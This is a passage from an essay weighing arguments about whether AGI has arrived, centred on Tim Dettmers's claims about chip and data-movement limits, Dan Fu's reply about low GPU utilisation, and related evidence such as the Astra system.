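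The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for years that predicting text is not a route to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed machines that learn how the world works mainly by observing it and then use that knowledge to plan. Running the same kind of language model on a faster chip would not answer his objection. Astra built working models of the ARC games from experience and used them to plan, which is some evidence against him. But those games have a few exact rules, which makes them much easier to model than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

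### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

Most of those who deny that AGI has arrived don't discuss the speed of computers, but Dettmers does. His argument begins with the difficulty of moving data. A processor keeps the data it needs most in small memories called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because the data has further to travel. As transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of data movement, so chips now devote most of their area to memory. He says engineers could easily build a chip with a peak of 10 exaflop/s but couldn't supply it with data fast enough to make that speed useful.

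His second step is that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. For years, better chips supplied much of that growth. Dettmers thinks GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, apart from one-time features such as arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Since further changes would only trade one advantage for another, developers now have to provide the exponentially growing resources themselves. In December 2025 he expected scaling to continue for one or perhaps two more years.

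Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of the chips' peak speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 were built on old hardware, and that no one had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips could do.

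Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. This is evidence against Dettmers's claim about chips, though some of the growth may come from the smaller number formats he regards as one-off gains. Astra is better evidence for Fu's claim about new hardware. It did far better than Sol and, if Huang's account of its training is right, was trained on a cluster of the size Fu had in mind. But OpenAI may also have improved its training methods, which could explain part of the gain.

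The 20 percent utilisation figure could support either Dettmers or Fu. Dettmers's argument predicts low utilisation because chips spend time waiting for data. Fu needs to show how much of that waiting better software can remove. Even perfect utilisation would make training only five times faster. If each equal improvement in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, a fivefold speedup is not enough for one more improvement.

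Low utilisation also lowers estimates of what existing machines can do. At 20 percent utilisation, instead of the 40 percent assumed in earlier examples, Colossus 2 would take twice as long to finish any training run.

Dettmers could rule out even a single demonstration only by showing that AGI requires more computation than existing machines could supply in a tolerable time, and he doesn't estimate how much it requires. Moving data makes a program slower, but a slow program can still demonstrate AGI. Under his exponential law, if developers can use 1,000 times more computation and each improvement takes ten times more than the last, they can make three more improvements. The law doesn't establish whether AGI is two improvements away or twenty. The brain has to move data too, so general intelligence is physically possible despite that constraint, though physical limits may make it impractical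 on chips like today's.

If Fu wants to show that AGI is coming, he has to fill a different gap in his argument, because spare computing power will produce a demonstration only if more computation supplies what current systems lack. It might, if longer training improves judgment. But the research agents already had money and time to spare, and extra data center capacity can't give a model the hands it would need for physical work.

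Fu's argument is much stronger when the question is cheap, widespread use. Raising utilisation from 5 to 50 percent would let the same chips serve ten times as many users. Dettmers doesn't really disagree about this. He notes that small companies have matched the leading models with far fewer resources, and he expects better software to let smaller operators run large models as efficiently as OpenAI does. According to the description of *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate between the two on The MAD Podcast, Fu says agents can now help with some of the hardest GPU programming, and Dettmers warns listeners to use agents or be left behind.

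Dettmers has also found that a capable system may not be worth using. He spent more than 100 hours building agents to sort his email and draft replies. The agents could do both, but he still had to find each draft, read it and often correct it. When he timed himself, he was faster with ordinary Gmail.
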